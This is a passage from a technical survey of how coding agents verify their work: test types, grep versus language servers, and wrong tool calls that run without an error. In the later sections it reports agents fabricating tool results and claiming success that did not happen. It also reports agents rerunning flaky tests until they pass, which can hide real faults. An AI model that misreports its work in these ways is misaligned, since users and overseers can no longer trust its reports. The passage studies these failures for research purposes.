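An end-to-end test uses the whole application as a user would. In the shop, a script could open the website, order goods for 99 euros, pay, and check that the invoice matches the checkout price. After the one-character repair described earlier, the invoice shows 89.10 euros, so the test fails. The agent does not have to work out the right price because the test takes it from the checkout.

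Somebody still has to choose the user journey and the amounts these tests use. The same script would pass with a 50-euro order, or with a 100-euro order, where checkout and invoice both come to 90. Osmani is therefore too generous when he calls the tests difficult to fool because the whole feature either works or doesn't. He suggests giving the agent a list of the application's features, written from the user's point of view and with expected results. The list helps most if a person has written or checked it, because an agent that writes its own is again predicting the expected results.

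End-to-end tests can also produce more informative failure reports than unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code. In Osmani's example, the unit test's output shows only that something timed out after 30 seconds. The end-to-end test's output includes a screenshot of a payment form that failed to load and identifies the step where the purchase stopped. But end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable. Osmani doesn't measure how much they improve an agent's finished code, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Luu isolated their effect.

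### Property-based tests

A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every valid input. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Suppose the shop's `refunds.py` works out the discount separately for each returned item. The owner's rule is that refunds must never exceed what the customer paid:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 500), min_size=1))
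def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(prices):
    refunded = sum(refund(p) for p in prices)
    assert refunded <= amount_paid(sum(prices))
```

The second-last line adds up the refunds for the individual items, and the last line compares the total with the payment for the whole order, both in cents. Hypothesis soon finds a list that fails and reduces it to a simple one, such as items for 1 and 99 euros, without anyone having to think of the order or calculate its price. The customer paid 90 euros for the two together, but neither item alone is expensive enough for a discount, so the refunds come to 100 euros.

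The agent can still choose a bad rule. "A larger order never costs less than a smaller one" is wrong for this shop, where the owner intends an order of 99 euros to cost 99 and an order of 100 to cost 90. A rule can also be too weak. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a sorting function that loses elements but passes any test that checks only whether the output is sorted.

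Agents have found real bugs with tests they wrote themselves. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. One report concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has none. NumPy's maintainers accepted a patch. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80 percent that the model had rated highest. They judged 56 percent of those 50 to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be worth sending to the maintainers. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the model.

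Naziri and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, ran the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. Of the 30 failures they sampled, 9 were real bugs. This count is stricter than that of Maaz and colleagues, who considered only failures that the agent had already judged to be bugs. Naziri and colleagues later filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated bugs that others had reported independently. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3.

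Such figures cannot show how many bugs the agents missed, but researchers can measure this by planting bugs. When Jing and colleagues told nine models to write property-based tests, the models each found between 42 and 83 percent of the planted bugs. Compared with an open-ended request to write a failing test, this instruction changed the share found by −8 to +42 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most. It seems this was mainly because it stopped after exposing a single bug when the request was open-ended, so its gain reflects thoroughness at least as much as the technique.

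Property-based tests mostly missed bugs because of their choice of inputs. In 31 percent of the sampled failures, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31 percent the generator's range did not include them. If the shop's test generated orders of at most four items, each priced up to 20 euros, no order would reach 100 euros and the test would miss the refund bug.

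### Differential tests

A differential test gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. It suits a rewrite, where the old system can supply the expected answers. Suppose the shop replaces an old pricing program that takes 2.5 percent off for returning customers. After the discount, a 31-euro order comes to 3,022.5 cents. The old program rounds half a cent up and charges 30.23 euros. The agent's new version uses Python's `round`, which rounds a half to the nearest even number, and charges 30.22. At 33 euros the two methods give the same price, so a single hand-picked example could easily miss the difference. Osmani advises using random inputs or a sample of real traffic for this reason.

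When a test takes its expected answers from the old program, those answers include the old program's mistakes. If the shop had compared its original discount function with the repaired one, the test would have reported the repair as an error. Osmani's remedy is a list of approved differences.

*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this developed at American Express for moving programs from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. The COBOL and Java versions both run on ordinary computers in a simulated environment, while an agent searches for inputs that reach code not yet covered. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of applying the method to a program of 33,429 lines. The two versions agreed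 on all 849 generated test cases, which covered 78 percent of the branches in the old code.

The researchers then planted 450 defects in the Java version to see how strong that agreement was as evidence. The tests caught 47.6 percent of the defects. They found every deleted write in the code they reached but missed the rounding and precision defects, which matter in financial software.

Translating the old system's tests is a weaker substitute for running the old system. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor produced Rust test suites that covered edge cases worse than the C++ originals 58 percent of the time.

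If there is no older system to compare against, an agent can check a result by getting it in two ways, as long as the two are independent. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study requested the same value from the PostgreSQL database through two different functions, and one function wrongly returned nothing. In Luu's Zstd experiment, agents that were asked to do differential testing never built two complete implementations. When they did write a piece of code twice, they tended to put the same bug in both copies.

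### Asking for a technique by name

Luu's experiment was about getting one's own code right, which is a different job from finding bugs in someone else's library. Luu ran each of 26 prompts 160 times and judged the finished Zstd programs with hidden tests. Most of the prompts named a testing or proof technique, but no technique did much better than giving no instruction.

Agents told to use a specific testing technique mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the technique. In 63 of the 160 runs where agents were told to use QuickCheck, a library for property-based testing, they checked only one property. Agents told to feed the program random data mostly sent meaningless bytes, which the program rejected at once. In 10 runs they generated random data with a valid structure, and they found real bugs in about half of those runs.

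In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the work with a newer model. The model passed all the hidden Zstd tests in over 99 percent of runs at medium effort, which left almost no room for a technique to help. On a harder task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc, many of the techniques did better than no instruction, and agents used them more sensibly. Luu warns that, with only 25 runs per prompt, the runs without instructions may simply have been unlucky. Although limited, the Pandoc result is the most direct evidence so far that these techniques improve an agent's own code.

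### Unreliable and slow tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the code. Osmani warns that flaky tests train an agent to run them again instead of fixing the fault. Rerunning is often reasonable, because if 20 tests each fail at random 2 percent of the time, at least one will fail in a third of all runs. But rerunning can also hide a real fault. If a repair introduces a bug that makes a test fail half the time, for instance when two customers buy the last item at once, an agent that allows itself three attempts has an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of seeing at least one pass. Running the test ten times and reporting the number of failures would nearly always expose the bug.

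Osmani gives no figures for this habit, and developers' experiences vary. In *Putting Claude up against our test suite*, the developer expected Claude to skip the flaky tests or delete their assertions, but it corrected some of the tests and, in other cases, the code they tested. In *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, Meissner describes a group of tests that made 60 percent of a project's automated runs fail. The AI's repairs eventually worked, but making them usable took far longer than producing them.

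According to Osmani, an agent runs slow tests less often and makes more changes between runs, so when a test fails it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Osmani recommends saving the heavier tests for just before the agent commits its work.

Property-based tests are especially prone to timing out because they repeat the same check on many inputs. At a fifth of a second per input, 200 inputs take 40 seconds. Jing and colleagues stopped any test still running after 30 seconds and counted it as failed, so a sound test could have failed only because it was slow. Cutting such a test to 100 inputs would bring it under the limit but roughly halve its chance of hitting a very rare fault.

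## Text search against language servers for finding code

An agent can test a caller of the function it changed only if it knows the caller exists. In the shop, a test of the 99-euro invoice would expose the `+ 1` in `invoices.py`, but the agent has no reason to write that test until a search leads it to the file. It can search with `grep`, or it can query a language server, the program behind the "go to definition" and "find references" commands in code editors. The few measurements so far suggest that whether a language server saves tokens, as toolmakers often claim, depends on the task and the model. They also suggest that its answer can be badly incomplete without any sign that something is missing.

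### Matching characters and resolving symbols

The command `grep -rn discount_percent .` prints every line that contains those characters. It needs no preparation and works on code that is too broken to run. But suppose `suppliers.py` has its own function called `discount_percent`, for wholesale orders. The output then mixes the uses of both functions, along with comments and longer names such as `old_discount_percent`. Text search also misses calls made under another name:

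```
from pricing import discount_percent as dp

def price_tag(total):
    return f"{dp(total)} percent off"
```

Here `grep` finds the import but not the call on the last line.

A language server resolves symbols, meaning it works out what each name refers to. *One Tool Is Enough* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. If the agent asks for the definition of `dp` on the last line, the server parses the file into a tree of statements and expressions. It looks for the name inside the function, then in any surrounding function, then in the rest of the file, and finally among Python's built-in names. Here it finds the import and follows it to `pricing.py`. For an expression such as `order.total()`, the server must first infer what kind of object `order` is, then search that object's class and the classes it inherits from.

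A "find references" query goes from a definition to the places that use it. Because the server resolves each use, it can leave out the wholesale function. However, a Python program can choose a function while it runs, as in `getattr(pricing, rule)(total)`, and a server that only reads the code often cannot tell which one. Ganji (2026), in *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research*, adds that servers for some languages are incomplete, and that a wrong configuration can stop a server from working properly.

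### Finding the file to change

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author study separate from the six-interface study by Xu and colleagues, found that toolmakers claimed language servers save tokens without publishing measurements. Xu then compared four setups: text search only, a language server only, both with a free choice, and both with an instruction to try the language server first. The agent could read files in every setup. Xu also planned to test a fixed summary of the repository's functions, but did not.

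The main measure was tokens per successful run:

tokens per successful run = tokens used in all successful runs / number of successful runs

The count covers everything the model reads and writes over all its turns. It excludes failed runs, so a tool can look efficient even if its failures use many tokens. If an agent succeeds five times at 800 tokens each and fails five times at 5,000 each, the measure gives 800, although the ten runs together used 5,800 tokens per success. Xu therefore committed to reporting a success rate beside every token figure.

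The first tasks were six SWE-bench Lite issues from the Python HTTP library Requests. The agent had to name the files that needed changing, and Xu checked its answer against the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task three times in each setup.

| Setup | Success rate | Tokens per successful run | Searches in all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 100% | 920 | 53 text |
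| Language server only | 100% | 971 | not given |
| Both, free choice | 100% | 919 | 50 text, 0 language server |
| Both, language server first | 89% | 945 | 51 text, 4 language server |

Opus used 6 percent more tokens with the language server, an increase of only 51 tokens per run. The server helped little because the issues typically named the relevant function, and a text search for that name led directly to the file.

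Xu concludes from the last row that forcing an agent to use the language server backfires. The evidence is two failed runs out of 18. The agent also largely ignored the instruction, so the row shows little about what happens when an agent does rely on the language server.

The differences were larger with two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118 percent more tokens with the language server than with text search (1,319 against 606), while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26 percent fewer (8,799 against 11,911). With text search, Haiku took more than 13 turns per task and read many irrelevant matches, so more of its token use could be avoided.

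Xu says that a language server compensates for the limitations of weak models but adds overhead that grows with model strength. The saving for Haiku fits the first claim. The figures do not fit the second, because Opus is stronger than Sonnet but had far less added overhead. The comparison between models also lists no success rates, despite Xu's own rule.

When the three models could choose freely, they used the language server for 0 to 6 percent of their searches. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference in a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, where agents seldom used an optional tool for looking up callers and mostly relied on `grep`. Xu suggests that models learned this preference from training text, which contains many examples of people running `grep` but few direct queries to language servers. Still, relying on `grep` worked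 well for the agents on these tasks.

### Listing every use of a function

Language servers should do better when the agent needs every use of a function. For the second experiment, Xu asked agents to list every call to five functions in `requests`, each used in several places.

Two measures describe such a list. Precision is the share of the listed places that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct places that are on the list. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. These are the results for Opus:

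| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Language server only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
| Both, free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |
| Both, language server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 1,499 |

Opus listed no false call sites when it used the language server, while about a quarter of those it listed using text search were wrong. Sonnet also reached a precision of 1.00 with the language server, and Haiku reached 0.93.

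The perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy because the answer key came from pyright, a type checker and language server for Python, which was also the agent's language server. An agent that copied pyright's output would never be marked as listing a false site. If pyright missed a real call and `grep` found it, the scoring would count that call as an error.

Recall was about 0.66 in every setup. Xu attributes the missing third to agents that were not thorough enough, but a quirk of the scoring seems more likely. All three models had exactly the same F1 score with text search, 0.706, and it would be surprising if models of such different strength were equally careless. If the answer key included the lines that import a function, for example, an agent that correctly listed only calls would lose recall in every setup.

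With the language server, Opus used 19 percent more tokens than with text search, Sonnet used 12 percent more and Haiku used 7 percent fewer. The increases occurred mainly because Xu's reference tool returned only a file name and a line number, so the agent had to open the file to see the call, whereas `grep` prints the matching line.

On this task, agents free to choose either tool used the language server 45 to 57 percent of the time without being prompted to. Xu takes this as a sign that models already recognise which questions suit it. But with both tools, Opus's precision was no better than with text search alone, and it used 19 percent more tokens. It may have merged the two sets of results, which would bring back the false matches from text search.

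### Ambiguous names

A language server helps much more when the function's name is not distinctive. Xu repeated the reference task on two TypeScript projects. In remeda, whose functions have distinctive names, text search had a precision of 1.00 and the language server added nothing. In hono, a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, text search had a precision of 0.51, and the language server raised F1 by 0.245 and cut token use by 12 percent.

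The six functions that Xu chose from hono show the same pattern within one project:

| Function | F1 gain from the language server | Share of the text-search list that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | 0.55 | 93% |
| `html` | 0.265 | 82% |
| `stream` | 0.428 | 75% |
| `getRuntimeKey` | 0.15 | 29% |
| `escapeToBuffer` | 0.08 | 16% |
| `decodeBase64` | none | 0% |

Part of this pattern follows from the formula for F1. If recall stays at 0.66 and the language server's precision stays at 1.00, its F1 is 0.80. Text search with a precision of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.57, so the language server's gain must be 0.23. The more useful finding is that text search's precision fell so low in real code, even though the agents could have opened the files and removed the false matches.

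`parseAccept` is an odd case because the name does not look ambiguous. If the answer key omitted some of its real uses, text search would have looked much worse than it was.

Xu proposes choosing the tool based on the name being searched for. An agent could run a quick text search first and switch to the language server if the results include many unrelated matches. In the shop example, it would keep using `grep` for `discount_percent` until someone added the wholesale function with the same name.

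### A rename with missing references

Renaming a function requires a complete search, because one missed caller can break the program. Xu asked agents to rename six helper functions in the requests package, each used in two to six files. After each run, Xu checked that the package still loaded and searched its text for the old name.

The language servers first failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. For the function `to_native_string`, the first server Xu tried found only 5 of 15 references. Pyright found 14, but only after the files containing them had been opened. Before that, a query at the definition, where an agent planning a rename would naturally start, returned only the definition itself, even after a 40-second wait. The same query returned 14 references once Xu had opened every source file.

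The TypeScript server has the same problem as pyright. In remeda, the function `purry` appears in 108 files, but a query at its definition returned only one result until the server had finished building its index, a record of which symbols occur where, about ten seconds later. Preparing the index for requests, which has only 19 source files, added about 15 seconds to each run, and larger projects take longer. Serena, an open-source toolkit that connects agents to language servers, can build the index in advance, and it waits for some servers to finish before it returns references across files.

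The one-result answer is dangerous because it looks normal, so the agent has less reason to try again than it would after a timeout or a crash. If the agent working on the shop code asks for references to `discount_percent` and receives only `pricing.py:1`, it can't distinguish that reply from the one it would get if nothing called the function. It might then rename the function without updating `checkout.py`, or delete the function as unused code.

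Xu ran the renames with a prepared index and added a setup where the language server returned each reference with its surrounding code.

| Setup | Successful renames | Files fully converted | Renames with a missed place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Language server, locations only | 67% | 93.0% | 33% |
| Language server, with surrounding code | 83% | 95.8% | 17% |

The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of three-quarters on renames for the setup with locations only, but the table gives one third. The table is more reliable because its three columns are consistent with one another.

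When the tool returned only locations, the agent spent many of its turns looking up lines that the tool could have included. Showing the surrounding code as well reduced the number of files the agent opened per run from 15.2 to 3.2, and its token use by 19 percent.

Both versions of the language server still failed to complete the rename of `default_hooks`, because a comment mentioned the old name. The language server does not index mentions in comments as references, so even a perfect index would have left it out. This one rename would account for all the failures of the better version. The package would still have run, but the comment would have referred to a function that no longer existed.

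Xu concludes that `grep` is the better default for editing, but the experiment favours `grep` because it used a text search to check whether the rename was complete. Similarly, the language server did better in the reference task, where answers were scored against pyright's output. Both standards are reasonable for their tasks, but neither result shows that one tool is better in general.

The agents also had to edit each place themselves. Many language servers can rename a symbol in a single operation, but Xu did not test this. It would prevent an agent from forgetting to edit a call the server knows about, but it might not update names in comments.

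Some changes require renaming several related names, and a complete list of references to each name does not settle which ones to change. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Apache Flink, a data-processing system, in which a developer replaced the idea of a "join hint" with a "query hint". The developer renamed 24 classes, methods and variables across 39 files but left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints` alone. A standard rename command handles one name at a time and cannot identify which others belong to the same idea. Claude Code renamed 6 of the 24. On ten other renames from Flink, with access to rename tools, it found 27 percent of the names that the developers had changed, and only 21 percent of its own renames were correct.

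Xu's study is small. It tested models from one company on a few libraries they had probably seen in training, with about six tasks of each kind and two or three runs per task. The paper also seems unfinished, since its limitations section says that Xu did not run the editing tests or try TypeScript, although the results include both. The most solid finding is that the index was incomplete, because it concerns what a program returned and does not depend on averages over a few runs. Percentages such as Sonnet's 118% could easily change with more tasks.

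### Why smaller models gain more

A much larger experiment supports the idea that weaker models benefit more from help with navigation. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 SWE-bench tasks, five times in each setup. The agents had to name the functions that the developers' fix changed. All of them had text search, and some also had a search by meaning and two code-graph tools, which look up a definition by name and list the code connected to it. The graph tools do roughly what a language server does.

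Bellam also included a placebo in which the extra tools had the same names, arguments and output format, but returned random definitions from the same project. This changed the information but kept the interface fixed, which the studies of tool interfaces had not attempted.

A 4-billion-parameter model named every changed function in 21.4 percent of runs with all the extra tools, compared with 11.4 percent with text search alone. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family improved only from 28.9 to 31.4 percent, which narrowly missed Bellam's threshold for statistical significance. For eight of the nine models, the real tools beat placebo tools that returned random results, so the gain came from the information the real tools provided. Two small models did worse with the placebo tools than with no extra tools.

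Larger models had less to gain from the extra tools because they found more code without them. With text search alone, the 32-billion-parameter model found all the relevant code in 63 percent of its runs, compared with 37 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the larger model had to work through a plain shell, it found less, and the extra tools raised its score by 10 points. The benefit therefore depends on how well an agent already searches, and only partly on the size of its model.

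Search by meaning produced most of the improvement. Adding the graph tools to it made a statistically significant difference for only one of the nine models. When the graph tools were the only addition to text search, they raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by nearly 8 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by a statistically insignificant 2 points or so.

A small model may not use the right code even when a tool shows it, and a complete list of callers is of limited use to an agent that cannot tell which caller matters. Bellam inserted one search result containing the correct definitions before the agent started. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 21 points, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's by only 7.

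### Putting structure into the text

If agents prefer `grep`, a developer can put the missing information where `grep` will find it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues analysed each project in advance and inserted comments that listed what each function calls and what calls it. In the shop, the result might look like this:

```
# used by: checkout, refunds, invoices
def discount_percent(total):
```

When a comment in the code lists a function's callers, any search that finds the function also shows its callers, without the agent having to choose another tool. With these comments, Codex's first five suggestions included every function that needed changing 2.2 percentage points more often. Codex also needed 1.6 fewer rounds, but used about 10 percent more input tokens. The main benefit was consistency, as differences between repeated runs fell by about half.

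The comments create new text matches. In projects where many functions call the same few helpers, the helpers' names appear in so many comments that they crowd out other search results. The researchers recommend listing only callers in such projects. The analysis also has to run again after edits, because if the agent adds a caller, the old comment will look complete but omit it.

### Training agents to navigate

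Xu tested models that had not been specially trained to use the language server, and suggests that models should learn which tool to choose. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on full repair tasks. It gave agents a tool based on pyright that could find definitions and references, list the symbols in a file, and show which functions call one another.

Two strong open models did slightly better with the tool even before any training on it. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.1 rose from 68.4 to 70.4 percent and took 77 turns per task instead of 82. GLM-4.7 rose from 66.2 to 67.6 percent and took 94.4 turns instead of 97.3. These gains are ten and seven tasks out of 500, small enough for chance to matter.

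In one example from xarray, a Python library for labelled data, a method called `swap_dims` was supposed to return a changed copy but also altered the original. The agent with the language server followed the definitions from that method to another one, which returned the original object instead of a copy, and fixed the bug in 57 steps. An agent in OpenHands used text search, read the code in fragments, ran tests repeatedly and failed after 91 steps. The two agents ran in different scaffolds, so the language server may not explain the whole difference.

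Song and colleagues then trained their own 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of other models solving the problem and using the tool properly. The resolve rate barely changed, from 61.4 to 61.0 percent, but input tokens fell by 23.7 percent, from about 5.5 million to 4.2 million per task, and turns fell by 17.5 percent.

That is a much larger saving than 51 tokens and suggests that a trained agent can use a language server efficiently on long tasks. Song and colleagues caution that the extra training also changed the model's behaviour in other ways. They did not train a second model on similar recordings without the tool, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the language server.

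Zhang, Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train RepoNavigator, an agent whose only tool jumps from a symbol to its definition. Half of the reward measured how closely the agent's list of functions matched the list in the developers' fix, and the other half was the share of its tool calls that worked. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the overlap between the two lists from 15.5 to 26.4 percent. In a separate test with a simpler reward, adding three more search tools reduced the overlap from 24.3 to 13.7 percent.

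Better navigation did not lead to many more repairs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training raised the overlap from 23.0 to 26.8 percent but raised the resolve rate only from 14.7 to 15.0 percent.

The single tool can also miss code if the agent starts in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues argue that repeated jumps from the right starting point reach all the code that needs changing, except where a program alters itself while running. An agent that starts in the shop's `invoices.py` can jump to `pricing.py`, but if it starts at `discount_percent`, it cannot jump back to the invoice because the function does not mention its callers.

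Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding an agent after every step. In the worked examples, the reward is

0.5 × (errors before − errors after) + 0.4 × (increase in safety) + 0.1 × (increase in confidence) − 0.5 × (1 if the tool call failed, otherwise 0)

The errors are the ones the language server reports in the code. Safety measures whether a proposed edit is ready to apply, and confidence is the tool's estimate of how likely it is to have found the intended symbol. If a rename reduces the errors from 5 to 2, raises safety from 0 to 1 and raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.94, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024, or 1.924. An agent cannot collect extra reward by creating errors and then removing them, because the loss and the gain cancel out.

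The paper defines this reward and proves some of its properties, but does not train a model with it. The reward covers only what a language server can detect. Changing `>` to `>=` in the shop fixes the customer's complaint without changing the number of reported errors, so the most important edit would earn nothing from the first term. If the server checked only the edited file, that term would not penalize a rename that broke three other files.

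Training therefore changes Xu's conclusion about cost, at least for long repair tasks, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes the conclusion about correctness. Training also can't fix an incomplete index. An agent trained to trust the language server may be more likely to act on an answer that lists only one of 14 references.

### What a navigation tool should report

Zhang's Lanser-CLI, which connects agents to language servers, already reports some limits of its answers. It marks truncated reference lists and provides a way to fetch the rest. It has separate error codes for missing symbols, ambiguous symbols and server timeouts. It also records the server's version, which would help explain why one server finds 5 references and another finds 14. But the environment details it lists do not include how much of the project the server had indexed, so the one-result answer could still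 look complete.

A more informative reply in the shop might look like this:

```
discount_percent, defined at pricing.py:1
calls found: 3, and 6 more in tests
  checkout.py:18   rate = discount_percent(total)
  invoices.py:27   rate = discount_percent(total + 1)
  refunds.py:12    rate = discount_percent(price)
files indexed: 12 of 12     list cut short: no
other text matches: 1 comment, at checkout.py:15
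not resolved: 1 call through getattr, at reports.py:33
```

The code on each line lets the agent see the `+ 1` without opening three files. The count of indexed files helps the agent tell whether nothing calls the function or the server has not finished indexing. The last two lines list places that a reference search would otherwise omit, so the agent can decide whether they matter for its task. If the index is not ready, the tool should wait or return an error instead of an incomplete list.

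Until tools report this, an agent can compare the results of the two kinds of search. If the language server finds one reference and `grep` finds the name on 15 lines, the agent should look at some of those lines before editing. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both miss calls whose names the program assembles at runtime.

Text search tools need to report their limits too. By default, ripgrep, a fast alternative to `grep`, skips hidden files and files that Git is set to ignore. If the shop generates its invoice code automatically and keeps it out of Git, a search can return nothing even though a caller exists. A list of the skipped folders would show the agent where else to look.

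## Wrong tool calls that run without an error

A language server with an unfinished index returns incomplete results even when the agent's query is correct. An agent can also make a wrong call that the tool carries out in full. For example, if it edits a file in the wrong folder, the editing tool makes the change and reports success. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) plants mistakes of this kind to measure how often they spoil an agent's final answer.

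### One wrong argument

Gurram's agents used simulated tools to handle requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and did not write code. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out afterwards what the right call would have returned.

Each model attempted each task twice. In one run, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with another valid value. For example, the user asked about London and the agent called `get_weather` for London, but the program changed the city to Manchester. The tool returned an ordinary weather report for Manchester. In other tasks, the program switched the patient, moved a date by 180 days or substituted a related drug. The agent could recover only by noticing that the result did not match the request and repeating the call.

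A validator that uses no language model judged the runs. It checks whether the agent called the required tools and whether the arguments that reached them were right. If the task changes something, such as a booking, it checks that the agent made exactly the right changes. It also compares values in the answer, such as temperatures, prices and dates, with what the correct call returns.

The validator needs a reference for which calls are correct. The benchmark came with a stored list, but in 38 percent of the checkable tasks the list contradicted the request the agent received, so Gurram derived the correct calls from the requests instead. The validator's verdict differed from the majority verdict of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none. The annotators had seen only a short description of each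 task, without the correct values.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the planted argument raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The outcome changed from correct to wrong in 286 pairs and from wrong to correct in 47. In 376 of the pairs, all the agent's calls in the planted run had a valid form and at least one of them ran. The error rate in these pairs rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. Agents solved 277 of these tasks without the planted argument, and failed 186 of those 277 with it.

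The gap between 22.0 and 44.7 points does not by itself show that wrong calls that run without an error do more harm than those that return one. In another 351 pairs, the model called no tool in either run. The validator marks both runs wrong, so these pairs lower the overall figure of 22.0. Gurram also selected the 376 pairs by what happened after the program had changed the argument, so the 44.7-point figure describes those runs and does not predict the effect on any given call.

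In 157 of the 286 spoiled tasks, the agent never made the call with the right argument. The validator fails any such run, whatever its answer contains, so part of the increase in failures follows from the scoring rule. But in 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool result did not support. If the other 22 counted as correct, the increase would still be 20 points.

The size of the effect may not hold for current agents. The models were old, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini, and the scaffold did not specify which arguments each tool takes. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without planted arguments rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent. However, an agent's own mistakes may be harder to notice than planted ones. An agent that asked for London can notice that the report it receives is for Manchester. If it chose Manchester itself by mistake, the report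 matches its call, and it can detect the error only by comparing them with the user's request.

### Why a clean run is worse than an error message

When a wrong tool call runs without an error, the agent has to catch the mistake by comparing the result with what it expected. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often six models do this. In some trials a tool call returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

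Agents flagged a problem in 91.3 percent of the trials where the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8 percent of those where it returned a wrong value. They also flagged a problem in 26.8 percent of the trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8 percent were probably false alarms. Kraishan also instructed two Claude models to check every result, but they flagged about as many wrong values with the instruction (59.6 percent) as without it (60.6 percent).

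The wrong values in Kraishan's study affected agents' reports to the user more than their actions, because the underlying data stayed correct. A coding agent that edits the wrong file, however, changes the project itself and then builds on that change.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository. It combined a search for the repository with a `cd` command, got no output and took this as success. The search had probably found nothing, in which case `dirname` returns a dot, meaning the current folder, and `cd` succeeds without changing folders. The agent built the whole site in the wrong place, and the first error appeared at step 23, when `git add` found no repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step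 3. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

Rerunning the agent and comparing the results may not reveal the mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly fails a task without an error, its wrong patches are nearly identical.

Researchers can also miss failures that raise no error. In their comparison of scaffolds, Alier Forment and colleagues misconfigured one MCP server's login details, so GitHub rejected every call. The record showed an ordinary cost, a partly finished job and no error. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the faulty setting. At first, more than 40 percent of the money spent on MCP runs appeared to have produced no completed work. That share fell to 12.9 percent after they fixed the setting and repeated the runs.

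### Invented tool results

Some of Gurram's agents reported results from tools that had never run. A rule-based check detected this in none of GPT-4o's runs and in 42.5 percent of runs by Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The true rates are probably higher, because the check missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

The scaffold caused much of this. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same response, and it gave priority to the final answer. The run then ended before the tool started, and the user received the model's guess at the result. Of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool, 462 ended this way. A scaffold can prevent this by stopping the model's output after a tool request, or by rejecting an answer that follows a request it has not yet run. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of its runs in this scaffold and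 in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The model also matters, since GPT-4.1-nano called a tool in 99 percent of its runs in the same scaffold.

An agent that invents results instead of running tools can look robust to corrupted tool calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with planted arguments, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Its error rate rose only from 94.9 to 95.4 percent because it was already wrong almost every time.

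Coding agents also invent results. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26 percent of their failed runs, mostly from the point where the agent no longer recovered. The scaffold records every command it runs, so it can at least check an agent's claim that tests passed against that record.

### What model judges missed

Gurram also scored the same pairs with language models as judges and with a simple text match. The table shows each method's estimate of how many points the planted argument added to the error rate.

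| Scoring method | All pairs | Pairs where the calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three model judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Text match | −3.2 | −9.6 |

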